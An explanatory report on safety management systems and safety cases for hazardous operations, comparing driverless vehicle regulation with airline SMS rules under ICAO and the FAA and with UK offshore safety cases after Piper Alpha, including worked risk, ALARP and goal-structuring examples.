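# Safety cases for autonomous systems operating without trained human operators

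## Safety management, safety cases and what a trained operator contributes

Aviation, rail, offshore oil and other hazardous industries protect people in three ways. Trained operators, usually licensed, run the equipment. Their employers maintain safety management systems, which are standing routines for finding and controlling hazards. In some industries, a company must also produce a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

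Driverless taxis, driverless trucks and some drones remove the trained operator, so safety management and the safety case have to do more to keep the operation safe. A machine operator takes that person's place. This is an automated system that performs the operating task with no trained person supervising it moment by moment. On the road, the machine operator is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. The engineering body SAE International wrote the standard definition, which appears in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposed rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA notes in the proposed rule that the term describes function and not safety, so a system that performs the whole driving task badly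 is still an ADS.

An ADS normally has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as certain places, speeds, weather or times of day. For example, California's permit for Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot allowed it to drive only on highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or heavy fog.

### Safety management systems and safety cases

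The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has the most developed rules on safety management systems (SMS). ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines an SMS as a "systematic approach to managing safety", including the necessary structures, responsibilities, policies and procedures. In practice, staff report hazards, and the company judges how likely and how severe the consequences could be, acts, and later checks whether the action worked. One identifiable person, the accountable executive, is responsible for the whole SMS.

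ICAO calls the organisations that must have an SMS "service providers". They include airlines, aircraft manufacturers, maintenance firms, some training schools, air traffic services and aerodromes. From 26 November 2026, ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the list to certified heliports and to companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally. The term would suit a robotaxi company equally well. ICAO also states that its rules do not shift a provider's responsibilities onto the state, and that a provider which hires a contractor without an SMS must manage the contractor's hazards within its own SMS.

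A safety case is narrower than safety management. NHTSA defines it as a structured argument, made of claims and a body of evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a given use in a specified environment". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers build one for a machine that learns from data. They start with the intended use, the design, the environment and the safety requirements for the whole system. Then they work out how each component, such as the one that detects pedestrians, could contribute to an accident. They use this to set safety requirements for the component, and test results provide evidence that it meets them. Someone must approve the finished case before deployment, and the company must maintain it for as long as the system runs, because a violation in service can invalidate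 it. The claims hold only inside the operational design domain (ODD).

An SMS is how an organisation manages safety over time, while a safety case is an argument that one system is safe in one use. If a robotaxi company moves into a snowier city, it can keep the same SMS, but its safety case needs new evidence. Either can be good while the other is bad. A company with diligent routines can still accept a weak argument, and an argument that was sound at approval becomes outdated if nobody monitors the fleet afterwards. Companies connect the two with safety performance indicators, such as hard braking per thousand miles, which they track in service to check whether the system is as safe as the argument assumed.

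Regulators now treat the safety management system (SMS) and the safety case as separate obligations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) includes both the SMS under which a manufacturer developed an automated driving system (ADS) and a valid safety case for that ADS among the requirements of the draft UN rules. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair told a UN session in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. NHTSA gave a reason for this approach in January 2025, when it wrote that the data, methods and metrics for a minimum standard of ADS performance did not yet exist. Without a decisive test, much depends on who reviews the manufacturer's safety case and how rigorously they challenge it.

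### Ways of checking a company

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards, if at all. Cars in the United States are self-certified. Once a manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, it may sell the vehicle or put it on the road without further action by NHTSA. As of January 2025, those standards contained no performance requirements for an ADS, so a company could generally install one in a compliant car without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA's main powers apply later, through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls, and the agency describes crash reporting as "principally reactive".

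Under type approval, a public authority must approve a product before anyone may sell or use it. The European Union has had such a procedure for the ADS of fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Delegation falls between self-certification and type approval. The regulator keeps the legal power to approve but authorises some of the company's own employees to make compliance findings on its behalf. This is attractive because company engineers know the product far better than a government office can, and a complex machine needs a very large number of findings. However, the employees making the findings are paid by a company that has an interest in the result.

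Whoever makes the decision can consider both an audit and a technical assessment. An audit checks whether the organisation has the processes it should have and follows them. For example, an auditor might pull twenty hazard reports from the past year and check whether each one got an owner, a decision and a follow-up. A technical assessment examines whether the safety argument is sound and the evidence sufficient. If the claim is that the car detects pedestrians at night in time to stop, the assessor might ask how many of the tests used dark clothing or wet roads. An auditor can truthfully record that a safety review took place without judging whether it reached the right conclusion. Companies and journalists often call both "audits", so people can easily credit an audit with more than it established.

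NHTSA's 2025 proposal, a voluntary programme called AV STEP, combined them. An independent assessor would have rated how fully the company conformed to industry standards, judged what any gaps meant for safety, and reviewed the safety case. NHTSA wrote that admission to the programme would show that the company had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the people and resources to deal with problems, but would not be an assurance of safety.

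An assessor is independent if it does not answer to the people who built the system, and external if it works for a different organisation. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify a machine-learning model before deployment. A separate department of the same company could do this, provided the development team has no control over it. A consultancy is external, but its independence is doubtful if the engineering team chooses it, pays it and can drop it. NHTSA seems to have had this in mind when it made its freedom to talk to the assessor a condition of AV STEP.

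### What a trained operator contributes

In an invented case, a captain is waiting to depart from a regional airport on a snowy night. The ground crew has sprayed the wings with de-icing fluid, and the captain has a table showing how long the fluid lasts in different kinds of snow or rain. While the aircraft queues, the snow turns into a mixture that is not in the table. The airline's dispatcher wants the flight to go because the crew will soon run out of legal duty hours. The captain declines, taxis back to the gate and files a report.

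The captain could recognise the danger because examiners had tested that knowledge before granting the licence. After licensing, ICAO expects states to carry out surveillance, meaning inspections and audits to verify that licence holders still perform at the required level of competency. If a pilot falls below that level, the authority can order retraining or take the licence away.

Competence of that kind mostly covers known situations. The table no longer applied, so the captain had to use judgement. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* why people are difficult to replace. Developers can no longer count on a suitably qualified human to respond safely to unusual situations, and must instead argue that the system will meet its safety standards under all anticipated conditions for its whole working life. The difficulty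 is that some conditions are not anticipated, as with that night's weather, which nobody who drew up the table had foreseen.

The captain also refused, against the wishes of an employer with money at stake. A machine can do something similar if its designers program it to stop when conditions leave the ODD. But the company sets the ODD's boundary and can usually change it, so the rule is self-imposed and does not act as a check on the company. The rule also works only when the system can tell that it has crossed the boundary, which Hodge and colleagues warn is not simple in complex environments. In their example, a car built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign, which is plainly outside the ODD, or a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD but which the car never properly learned.

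Because there was no crash or damage at the airport to investigate, the airline will not learn that its table has a gap unless the captain reports it. ICAO defines operational personnel by this role, as people "in a position to report safety information", and includes cabin crew, mechanics and ground handlers as well as pilots. Machines record far more than any captain remembers, but somebody has to decide which events in the logs count as near misses and search for them. A hazard that the software failed to recognise may leave no obvious trace.

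Finally, the captain is personally accountable. A captain who makes a bad decision has to explain it, may lose their career over it, and is aboard the aircraft. A regulator can suspend a driverless fleet, but that penalty falls on a company. The accountable executive is an individual, but answers for the management system as a whole rather than for a particular departure.

Trained operators also make mistakes. Another captain might have gone, and much of any SMS exists to catch the errors of the people it covers. A machine does not get tired or worry about annoying the dispatcher. A driverless fleet could crash less often than human drivers do and still have nobody in the vehicle who can refuse a trip, report a near miss or answer for a decision. Crash rates measure how well the machine performs the driving task, but they give little information about these other contributions.

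### What "without a trained operator" covers

AV STEP's first step was for vehicles with "fallback personnel", specially trained people who supervise continuously and take control when necessary to prevent a hazard. Its second step was for vehicles without them, where in NHTSA's words the ADS "must be able to safely respond to all driving scenarios" without such help. Operation without a trained operator means the second category. The vehicle may be empty, like a driverless truck, or it may carry passengers, who choose a destination but have no training and no duty to watch the road.

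Test cars with safety drivers, driver-assistance features that a human must supervise all the time, and aircraft that a licensed pilot flies from the ground are outside the scope, although people loosely call them autonomous. Conditional automation, in which the car drives itself on a motorway but a licensed driver must resume control when the system reaches its limits, is a borderline case. It counts as an ADS, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the new UN rules apply to it, but a trained operator is still in the seat.

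Remote assistants answer a vehicle's queries or suggest a course from a distance, but they do not steer it. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time and is an operator in the full sense. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* presents remote assistance largely as a way to avoid the cost and delay of sending someone out to a stuck vehicle. Assistants may be skilled and well trained, but they do not watch each vehicle continuously. If help depends on a request from the vehicle, their skill is useful only after the software has detected the need for it. They can also give bad advice. NHTSA therefore wanted applicants to state how many people would handle such interventions, where they would be located, how fast they would respond and what control they would have over the vehicle.

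### Four questions

The same four questions apply to any hazardous operation, whether a person or a machine runs it.

1. **Who wrote the standard?** For the captain's flight it was ICAO and a national authority. For a machine operator it may be a regulator, an industry body or the company itself.
2. **Who checked that the company met it?** This could be a government inspector, an employee with delegated powers, a hired assessor, or nobody until after the first crash.
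3. **On what evidence?** A checker may have seen procedures, test results, simulations or records from the road, and may have had to take the company's word for which ones mattered. NHTSA complained in 2025 that public information about ADS is often "filtered through the companies" promoting them.
4. **What stood in for the trained operator?** The answer has to cover competence, judgement, reporting, refusal and accountability, and a company that can point to good driving software has so far dealt with only the first and perhaps part of the second.

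## How airlines manage safety under ICAO and FAA rules

Airlines follow safety management rules that ICAO sets internationally and each state writes into its own law. ICAO's requirements appear in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, and are either Standards or Recommended Practices. Under ICAO's *Annex 19* (2016), a state that cannot comply with a Standard must notify ICAO of the difference, but it need only "endeavour to conform" to a Recommended Practice.

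The American counterpart is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to require an SMS at every airline. FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) introduced the requirement and gave airlines three years to comply. Part 5 now also requires existing charter and commuter operators, some sightseeing companies and companies that both design and build aircraft to have an SMS by 28 May 2027, according to eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the government's online text of the rules.

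### The four components

ICAO divides a safety management system (SMS) into safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion, which together contain twelve elements. The FAA's Part 5 uses the same four components.

Safety policy has five elements: management commitment, lines of accountability, the appointment of a safety manager, emergency planning and documentation. The accountable executive signs the policy, which must state what behaviour the company will not accept and when it will not discipline people. In the United States, this executive must have final authority over operations and control the money and staff, so they cannot blame someone else for refusing to fund a fix. ICAO lets the executive delegate tasks but not accountability. The company must also decide which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

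Safety risk management has two elements: finding hazards, and assessing and controlling their risks. ICAO expects companies to look for hazards both before and after something goes wrong. Under Part 5, an airline must go through this process whenever it introduces or revises a system, writes a new operating procedure, or discovers a new hazard or a control that does not work.

Through safety assurance, the airline monitors its safety performance to find out whether its controls worked as intended, manages change, and continually improves the SMS itself. Safety promotion consists of training and communication. ICAO wants the airline to tell staff why it introduced or changed a procedure, presumably because people follow a rule more reliably when they know its purpose.

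### One hazard, worked through

The airline in this example is invented, but the method and rating tables come from ICAO's 2018 manual. The airline lands 500 times a month at an airport surrounded by hills. A first officer reports that controllers kept the flight high until late, that the aircraft was still 20 knots too fast at 1,000 feet, and that it touched down far along the runway. Pilots call this an unstable approach. An aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing by a certain height. If it is not, the crew should climb away and try again, which is called a go-around.

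The safety office searches a year of flight recordings and finds that the first officer's flight was not an isolated case. This airport had 120 unstable approaches in 6,000 landings, or 20 per 1,000, compared with 4 per 1,000 on the rest of the network.

The office then has to separate the hazard from its consequences. ICAO notes that people often confuse the two. Here the hazard is the late, steep descent, and its most important consequence is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. A group of pilots and analysts rates that consequence for likelihood, from 1 to 5, and for severity, from A to E. They then use ICAO's example tables to determine from the two ratings whether the risk is acceptable.

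| Likelihood | A: catastrophic | B: hazardous | C: major | D: minor | E: negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4: occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
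| 1: extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The group takes the worst foreseeable outcome, a destroyed aircraft and several deaths, and rates its severity A. It rates the likelihood 3, or remote, which ICAO describes as unlikely but possible and as having occurred rarely. The combined rating of 3A is intolerable, so the airline must reduce the risk or stop the flights.

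The result depends heavily on those two choices. If the group had pictured an aircraft stuck in wet grass with one passenger seriously hurt, it might have chosen severity B, and 3B is tolerable. If it had relied on the airline's own short history at the airport, it might have called an excursion improbable, which the table defines as "not known to have occurred", and 2A is also tolerable. The matrix provides useful common terms for discussing risk, but it does not measure risk.

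The airline chooses three controls. It asks the air traffic control unit to clear its flights to descend earlier, adds the approach to the next round of simulator training, and tells crews that they must go around at this airport if the aircraft is not stable at 1,000 feet. American rules would require the airline to notify the unit anyway, since a company that finds a hazard must tell any organisation it works with that could address it. The rules would also require the airline to judge, before introducing the controls, whether the remaining risk will be acceptable. The group re-rates the risk as 2A, which is a forecast because nobody has yet flown with the controls in place. A manager with the authority to accept the risk does so.

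To test the forecast, the airline chooses a safety performance indicator (SPI), the number of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings at this airport. It uses a rate so that a month does not look more dangerous just because it had more landings. It also tracks runway excursions and the share of pilots who have completed the new training. Excursions matter most, but they are so rare that a year without one is little evidence of safety. ICAO warns that a company relying on accident counts can feel safe when it is "perilously close to an accident".

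Next comes the alert level. ICAO's suggested method takes the average of the preceding period and adds one or two standard deviations, a measure of how widely the figures spread around their average. Suppose the monthly counts over the past year were 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15. The average is 10 and the standard deviation 3. Per 1,000 landings that makes 20 and 6, so the alert levels are:

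- first level: 20 + 6 = 26 per 1,000
- second level: 20 + (2 × 6) = 32 per 1,000

With about ten events a month, the rate would exceed the first level by chance roughly one month in seven, and the second about once in three years. A rate above the first level is therefore worth looking into, but is less cause for concern than a rate above the second.

After the controls take effect, the monthly rate drops to 12, then 10, then 14. In the seventh month it jumps to 34. The safety office investigates and learns that new controllers, who had not been told about the arrangement, were holding flights high again. The airline repeats its request and asks the unit to add the earlier descent to its written procedures. Once the rate settles, the airline has to recalculate the alert levels, because a threshold of 32 would let the improved rate more than double without triggering an alert.

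ICAO acknowledges that this method sets more lenient alert levels when the past record is more erratic. If the standard deviation had been 10, the second level would have been 40, and the jump to 34 would not have reached it. ICAO also cautions that alert levels suit purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as engine monitoring, better than systems in which people play a large part. By that reasoning, they might suit a driverless fleet, at least for the kinds of event its engineers have thought to count.

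### Where the system needs trained people

The example began with a first officer who knew the approach was wrong and was willing to report it. That willingness depends on what happens to people who report. Under Annex 19, states must keep safety reports out of disciplinary, civil and criminal proceedings, except in cases of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime, or when an authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the damage to future reporting.

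In the United States, pilots' and flight attendants' unions asked FAA for an explicit guarantee that airlines would not use reports against the people who filed them. Part 5 provides weaker protection. It requires a confidential system in which employees can report without fear of reprisal, but still lets airlines discipline, for example, someone who wilfully ignores procedures. FAA's reasoning seems sound, but an employee who is unsure whether a mistake could lead to discipline may still keep quiet.

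Reporting was already common among pilots. The FAA counted 59 airlines out of 90 with an established employee reporting programme. When it estimated the rule's cost, it expected only 3 airlines to have to add a programme for pilots and 32 to have to add one for flight attendants.

Airlines also need crews to explain what flight recordings leave out. A recording can show that an aircraft was 20 knots fast at 1,000 feet, but not that the controller had cleared it to descend late, or that the captain had considered a go-around and decided against it. Many airlines therefore have a trusted fellow pilot, often from the union, who can contact the crew privately and ask what happened. If crews misjudged the descent, the airline should retrain them, but if the clearance came too late for them to slow down in time, it should talk to air traffic control.

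Finally, licensed people carry out the controls. The rule on go-arounds at 1,000 feet works only if captains obey it, even when they are tired, running late and carrying passengers with connections to make. ICAO calls people both a source of safety risk and a solution to it, and recommends that companies consult the people who will use a procedure before adopting it.

A company without pilots would need a substitute for each of these steps, but it can update the software on every vehicle overnight, whereas an airline cannot retrain all its pilots that quickly.

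### Outside checks

An airline needs an operator certificate from its state before it may fly passengers commercially, and for international carriers the state must also find the SMS acceptable. The regulator may see little of the SMS itself. When FAA introduced its rule, the only document each airline had to submit was a plan for setting up its SMS, which the agency then approved, although FAA can ask for anything else that shows compliance. Existing charter operators need only send FAA a declaration, by May 2027, that they comply.

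After that, much depends on inspectors, whom states must train and hold to minimum qualifications. Judging whether an airline understands its own risks is harder than checking equipment, such as whether a fire extinguisher is in date. Several companies and trade associations told the FAA in 2010 and 2011 that inspectors would need proper training to assess an SMS, and two of them doubted that the agency could handle the surge of plans. ICAO's manual suggests concentrating inspections where they matter most, based on signs such as an airline's financial health, the turnover of its safety managers and how promptly it has fixed earlier problems.

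The state safety programme, a state's set of laws and activities for managing aviation safety, sits above the individual airline. Its main advantage is that it has data from many companies. If five airlines each see a few unstable approaches at the same airport, none may think them worth acting on, but an analyst with all five sets of reports can see the pattern.

ICAO audits states, not airlines. Since 1999 it has run the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which it says is meant to determine whether each state can oversee safety effectively. A good result means that the state has laws, qualified staff and a working inspection system, but it is not direct evidence that a particular airline is safe.

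The airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), also runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which its members must pass to keep their membership. The FAA mentions that carriers commonly require IOSA registration of their business partners, so an airline that loses its registration may lose partners too. This gives the audit some commercial force. IOSA is external to the airline, but its independence is less clear because the body that sets the standard belongs to the industry it audits.

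### Who chooses the numbers

All these checks share a weakness, which is that the airline decides what to measure. ICAO lets the organisation choose the most useful safety indicators, and the regulator reviews and accepts them as part of accepting the SMS. The manual allows the regulator to accept the indicators later, because a new airline often has too little data to propose good ones. Part 5 likewise requires the company to define its own process for deciding what risk is acceptable.

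Suppose the invented airline had chosen a single indicator for its whole network. It makes 20,000 landings a month, including the 500 at the difficult airport. It would normally record 10 unstable approaches a month there and 78 elsewhere, or 4.4 per 1,000 landings overall. If unstable approaches at the difficult airport doubled, the network rate would rise only to 4.9, a change about as large as ordinary monthly variation. An inspector would find an indicator, an alert level and minutes of regular review meetings, all as the rules require, but neither the inspector nor the airline would know about the hills at the difficult airport.

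ICAO also warns that a target capping the number of safety reports discourages people from reporting, while a target setting a minimum encourages trivial reports. It adds that managers whose pay depends on a target may meet it without improving safety.

One remedy would be for the regulator to specify how safe an airline must be. Four aviation trade groups asked FAA to define an "acceptable level of safety" because they feared each inspector would otherwise invent one. FAA declined, replying that the term did not appear in the rule itself and that airlines should use the existing safety regulations as their baseline. This answer is fair but incomplete, because the SMS was supposed to start from compliance with every regulation and deal with what the regulations leave out.

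ICAO used to require each state to establish an acceptable level of safety performance, expressed as indicators and targets for its aviation system. Many states found this difficult, and ICAO replaced the requirement in Amendment 2 to Annex 19, which has applied since 26 November 2026. States must now set indicators for their aviation system, with targets "where appropriate". The amendment also appears to drop an older recommendation that states ensure each company's indicators and targets are acceptable to the state. But states must now periodically assess each company's SMS and monitor its safety performance, whereas ICAO had previously only recommended a periodic review of performance. Oversight therefore depends more on the quality of the inspectors.

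The usual argument for this freedom, and a good one, is that prescriptive rules miss local hazards. A national regulator would not have written a rule about late descents into one airport in the hills. A national limit on unstable approaches would be too strict for some airports and too lax for others. Airlines also vary widely in size. When the FAA wrote its rule, a third of the 90 carriers had ten aircraft or fewer, while a tenth had more than 270. Industry commenters argued strongly against prescription because operations change too quickly, although they also worried that a looser rule would leave too much to interpretation. The FAA compromised by requiring certain processes and letting each airline choose its methods. An SMS adds to the detailed rules about licences, maintenance and equipment, which remain in force.

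But this argument supports letting companies choose some of their indicators, not all of them. ICAO's own manual describes benefits of having the state pick suitable indicators for companies to monitor and share. A regulator could require every airline to report unstable approaches by airport, using one definition, and let each add indicators suited to its own routes. The regulator could then compare companies and would know something about the risk that didn't depend on what each company chose to count. Without that knowledge, it can end up trusting a system that is documented but mostly not followed, as Canada's regulator did before the Lac-Mégantic derailment.

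### Evidence that SMS reduces accidents

The main evidence for the FAA's SMS rule was a retrospective review of accidents involving US airlines between fiscal years 2001 and 2010. FAA analysts identified 123 accidents with causes that an SMS could have mitigated, down from 172 in an earlier version of the analysis. The review shows that many accidents had organisational causes of the kind an SMS addresses. But because almost any warning sign looks obvious after an accident, it cannot show that the airlines would have spotted those causes in time, nor can it show that they would have spent money to address them.

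FAA expected the rule to cost airlines $224.3 million over ten years and to bring benefits of between $205.0 million and $472.3 million, mostly by preventing deaths, injuries and damage, so at the low end the costs would exceed the benefits. The cost figure leaves out what airlines would spend on fixing the hazards they found, which FAA did not estimate. One trade group argued that small carriers have too few incidents for an SMS to pay for itself. FAA answered mainly that Congress had ordered the rule and that a small airline could run a simple SMS. It estimated the average cost for carriers with nine aircraft or fewer at $164,500 a year.

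The actual effect of an SMS is hard to measure because all American airlines faced the same deadline, which left no group of similar airlines without an SMS to compare them with. Accident rates had also fallen substantially in the decade before the rule, so a further fall could be a continuation of that trend. Accidents are also very rare. An airline with 200,000 flights a year and a risk of one serious accident per million flights should expect two in ten years, but it has about a 14% chance of having none even if nothing improves. If an SMS halved its risk, that chance would rise only to 37%. One airline's accident record is therefore weak evidence of whether its SMS works. Researchers have to pool data from many airlines, and the differences between those airlines make the effect harder to isolate.

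IATA regularly points to lower accident rates among airlines on its IOSA register. This is weak evidence that the audit causes the difference, because airlines that seek registration may be richer, fly newer aircraft and operate from countries with better regulators.

A well-run SMS seems likely to prevent some accidents. The mechanism is plausible, and the worked example shows how an airline could catch a problem long before anyone gets hurt. The size of the effect is much less certain, so a regulator should not count merely having an SMS as a known reduction in risk.

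### Remotely piloted aircraft and Amendment 2

ICAO has nonetheless kept extending the SMS requirement. The ICAO Council adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025, and Web Manuals, a supplier to the aviation industry, reports that it took effect on 4 November 2025. The amendment covers international operators of remotely piloted aircraft and the approved organisations that maintain those aircraft. An operator's SMS must be acceptable to its home state, as an airline's must.

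States had until 26 October 2026 to notify ICAO of any differences between their own rules and the amended annex. ICAO expected both states and companies to need one to two years to put the extension into effect, so practice will lag behind the legal date. In its impact assessment, ICAO states that an SMS will reduce serious incidents and accidents among these operators, but it gives no figures.

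The extension also does not cover machine operators as such. A remotely piloted aircraft still has a pilot, so crew reports and conversations about flight data remain possible. A drone company that flies only within one country is exempt from the requirement, whether a person or a machine is flying, and is subject to national drone rules instead. Amendment 2 recommends that states periodically consider requiring an SMS in other parts of aviation, and ICAO gives ground handling as an example. A state could follow that recommendation by extending the requirement to domestic drone companies, but Annex 19 does not oblige it to.

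## Safety cases after Piper Alpha and the failure of the Nimrod case

An airline must show its regulator that it has a working SMS, but it does not have to argue in writing that a particular aircraft or route is safe. Oil and gas companies in British waters must write such an argument for every platform and drilling rig they run. The European Commission later used the British arrangements as a template for much of its offshore law, according to *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), an evidence review for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

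### From prescriptive rules to safety cases

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a pressure relief valve from one of its pumps and fitted a metal plate over the opening. That evening another pump stopped, and the night shift started the first pump without knowing that its valve was missing. Condensate, a light and very flammable fuel, leaked past the plate and exploded. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had to infer this sequence because much of the platform had sunk, but he thought it the most likely one.

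Under the platform's permit system, a written permit should have told the night shift which pump was out of use, but Cullen found that staff routinely departed from the procedure and that managers had failed to notice. Government inspectors visited in June 1988, a few weeks before the fire. Cullen judged their inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

Before Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha disaster, British law mostly required offshore companies to carry specified equipment and have it examined at set intervals. A company could comply without asking how a fire might start on its platform or whether the crew could escape. The report made 106 recommendations. The central one, as HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006) summarises it, was that the operator or owner of every installation should prepare a safety case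 and submit it to HSE for acceptance.

The first safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, and from the end of November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the cost to the industry by then at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. New "goal-setting" regulations supported the safety cases (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the method to the company. For example, it might require that the crew can reach the lifeboats during a fire, whereas a prescriptive rule would fix the width of the corridor.

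One reason to have the company make the safety case is that it knows more than the regulator. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, lists this imbalance among the motives for having safety cases. The same imbalance also makes it hard for the regulator to spot a weak case.

### What the current regulations require

The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), put the main duties on the "duty holder", the operator of a production platform or the owner of a drilling rig. The operator of a new platform must submit its safety case to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, in which HSE works with the government's energy department, at least six months before starting up. It may not start until the regulator accepts the case.

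In an offshore safety case, the company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, and taken or planned suitable measures. It must also show that its safety management system (SMS) is adequate and audited.

After acceptance, the company must follow the safety procedures it described, and breaking them is a crime. It must get fresh acceptance for any material change and review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years. The regulator can order revisions, and if it does not accept them it can suspend the case, which stops the installation. It can also prohibit operation if it thinks the measures against major accidents are insufficient. By comparison, NHTSA's main powers over an ADS begin after the vehicles are on the road.

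Two provisions of the regulations matter for operation without people. A company has a defence for departing from its own procedures if following them would not have been in the interests of health and safety and there was no time to revise the case. This leaves room for trained operators to use their judgement, but it depends on somebody being there to do so. When a company decides whether an event such as a fire would count as a major accident, it must also treat a normally unattended installation as if people were on it, so it cannot shorten its list of hazards by removing the crew.

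Besides the safety case itself, the company must set up a verification scheme for its critical equipment, which means any part whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. Examples are gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves, and the definition expressly includes computer programs. A verifier examines the designs, tests the equipment, looks at work in progress and reports the findings to the company. The company must record any reservations the verifier has about the scheme or the list of critical equipment. It must consider these reservations and, when it submits the case, state that the equipment and its maintenance are suitable.

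Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for, and they must be independent enough of the management system to stay objective. They need not come from outside the company, although in practice companies hire outside firms. The company picks the verifier, pays for the work and receives the reports. Verifiers also mostly check equipment. They may confirm that every gas detector works even though the safety argument that relies on those detectors is wrong, and finding errors in the argument is largely the regulator's job.

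### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and does not usually set a number for acceptable risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if it can show that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

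Suppose a company is considering building a blast wall on a platform, between a gas compressor and a control room where ten people work. The wall costs £1 million. Engineers estimate that it would cut the yearly chance of an explosion killing all ten from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The platform has 20 years left.

- deaths prevented: (0.001 − 0.0002) × 10 people × 20 years = 0.16
- value at £2 million per death prevented: £320,000
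- cost divided by benefit: about 3

The wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company probably still has to build it, because a ratio of 3 is not clearly a gross disproportion. The law sets no fixed ratio, and people can reasonably disagree about what the limit should be.

The answer also depends on the engineers' estimates. If they had put both chances ten times lower, the benefit would be £32,000, the ratio would be about 31, and the company could probably leave the wall out. So ALARP is stricter than asking whether a risk falls in the "tolerable" part of a matrix, but it depends just as much on who estimates the likelihood.

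### A small argument in goal structuring notation

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, which can make it hard to follow the reasoning that connects a test report to the claim of safety. Researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation (GSN) in the 1990s to show that reasoning in a diagram. *Safety Case Development*, an early paper, proposed a goal-based notation to structure the case and make it easier to maintain. In GSN, a rectangle holds a goal, meaning a claim, and a parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a solution, meaning evidence, and a rounded box holds the context in which the claim applies.

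Here is a small argument about an invented compressor module, with indentation in place of the shapes and arrows.

- Goal G1: An explosion in the compressor module is less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year.
  - Context C1: The platform is in normal production and the ventilation is running.
  - Strategy S1: An explosion needs a leak, a failure to shut off the gas, and a source of ignition. Argue that each is unlikely.
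    - Goal G2: A leak big enough to explode happens no more than once in 10 years.
      - Solution Sn1: inspection records, and the leak history of similar modules.
    - Goal G3: The detectors trigger the shut-off valves in at least 99 leaks out of 100.
      - Solution Sn2: 500 test releases of methane, of which the detectors missed one.
    - Goal G4: A leak that continues will ignite no more than 1 time in 50.
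      - Solution Sn3: certificates for the spark-proof electrical equipment, and the permits for welding.

Multiplying the three limits gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000 per year, which is comfortably better than the top goal requires.

Now a maintenance technician points out that the module also handles condensate. The designers put the detectors near the ceiling because methane is lighter than air, but condensate vapour is heavier than air and collects near the floor. If a quarter of leaks are condensate and the detectors miss all of them, the annual chance of an explosion from condensate alone is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,000. Including methane leaks raises the total to about 1 in 1,900. This is about 26 times the risk implied by the argument, so the top goal is false.

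The evidence is still accurate. The detectors caught 499 of 500 releases, and a verifier who watched the tests could honestly sign for them. The fault is in the step from Sn2 to G3, which assumes that every leak behaves like methane. The company could fit detectors near the floor and repeat the tests with condensate, or it could stop sending condensate through the module and write that limit into the context.

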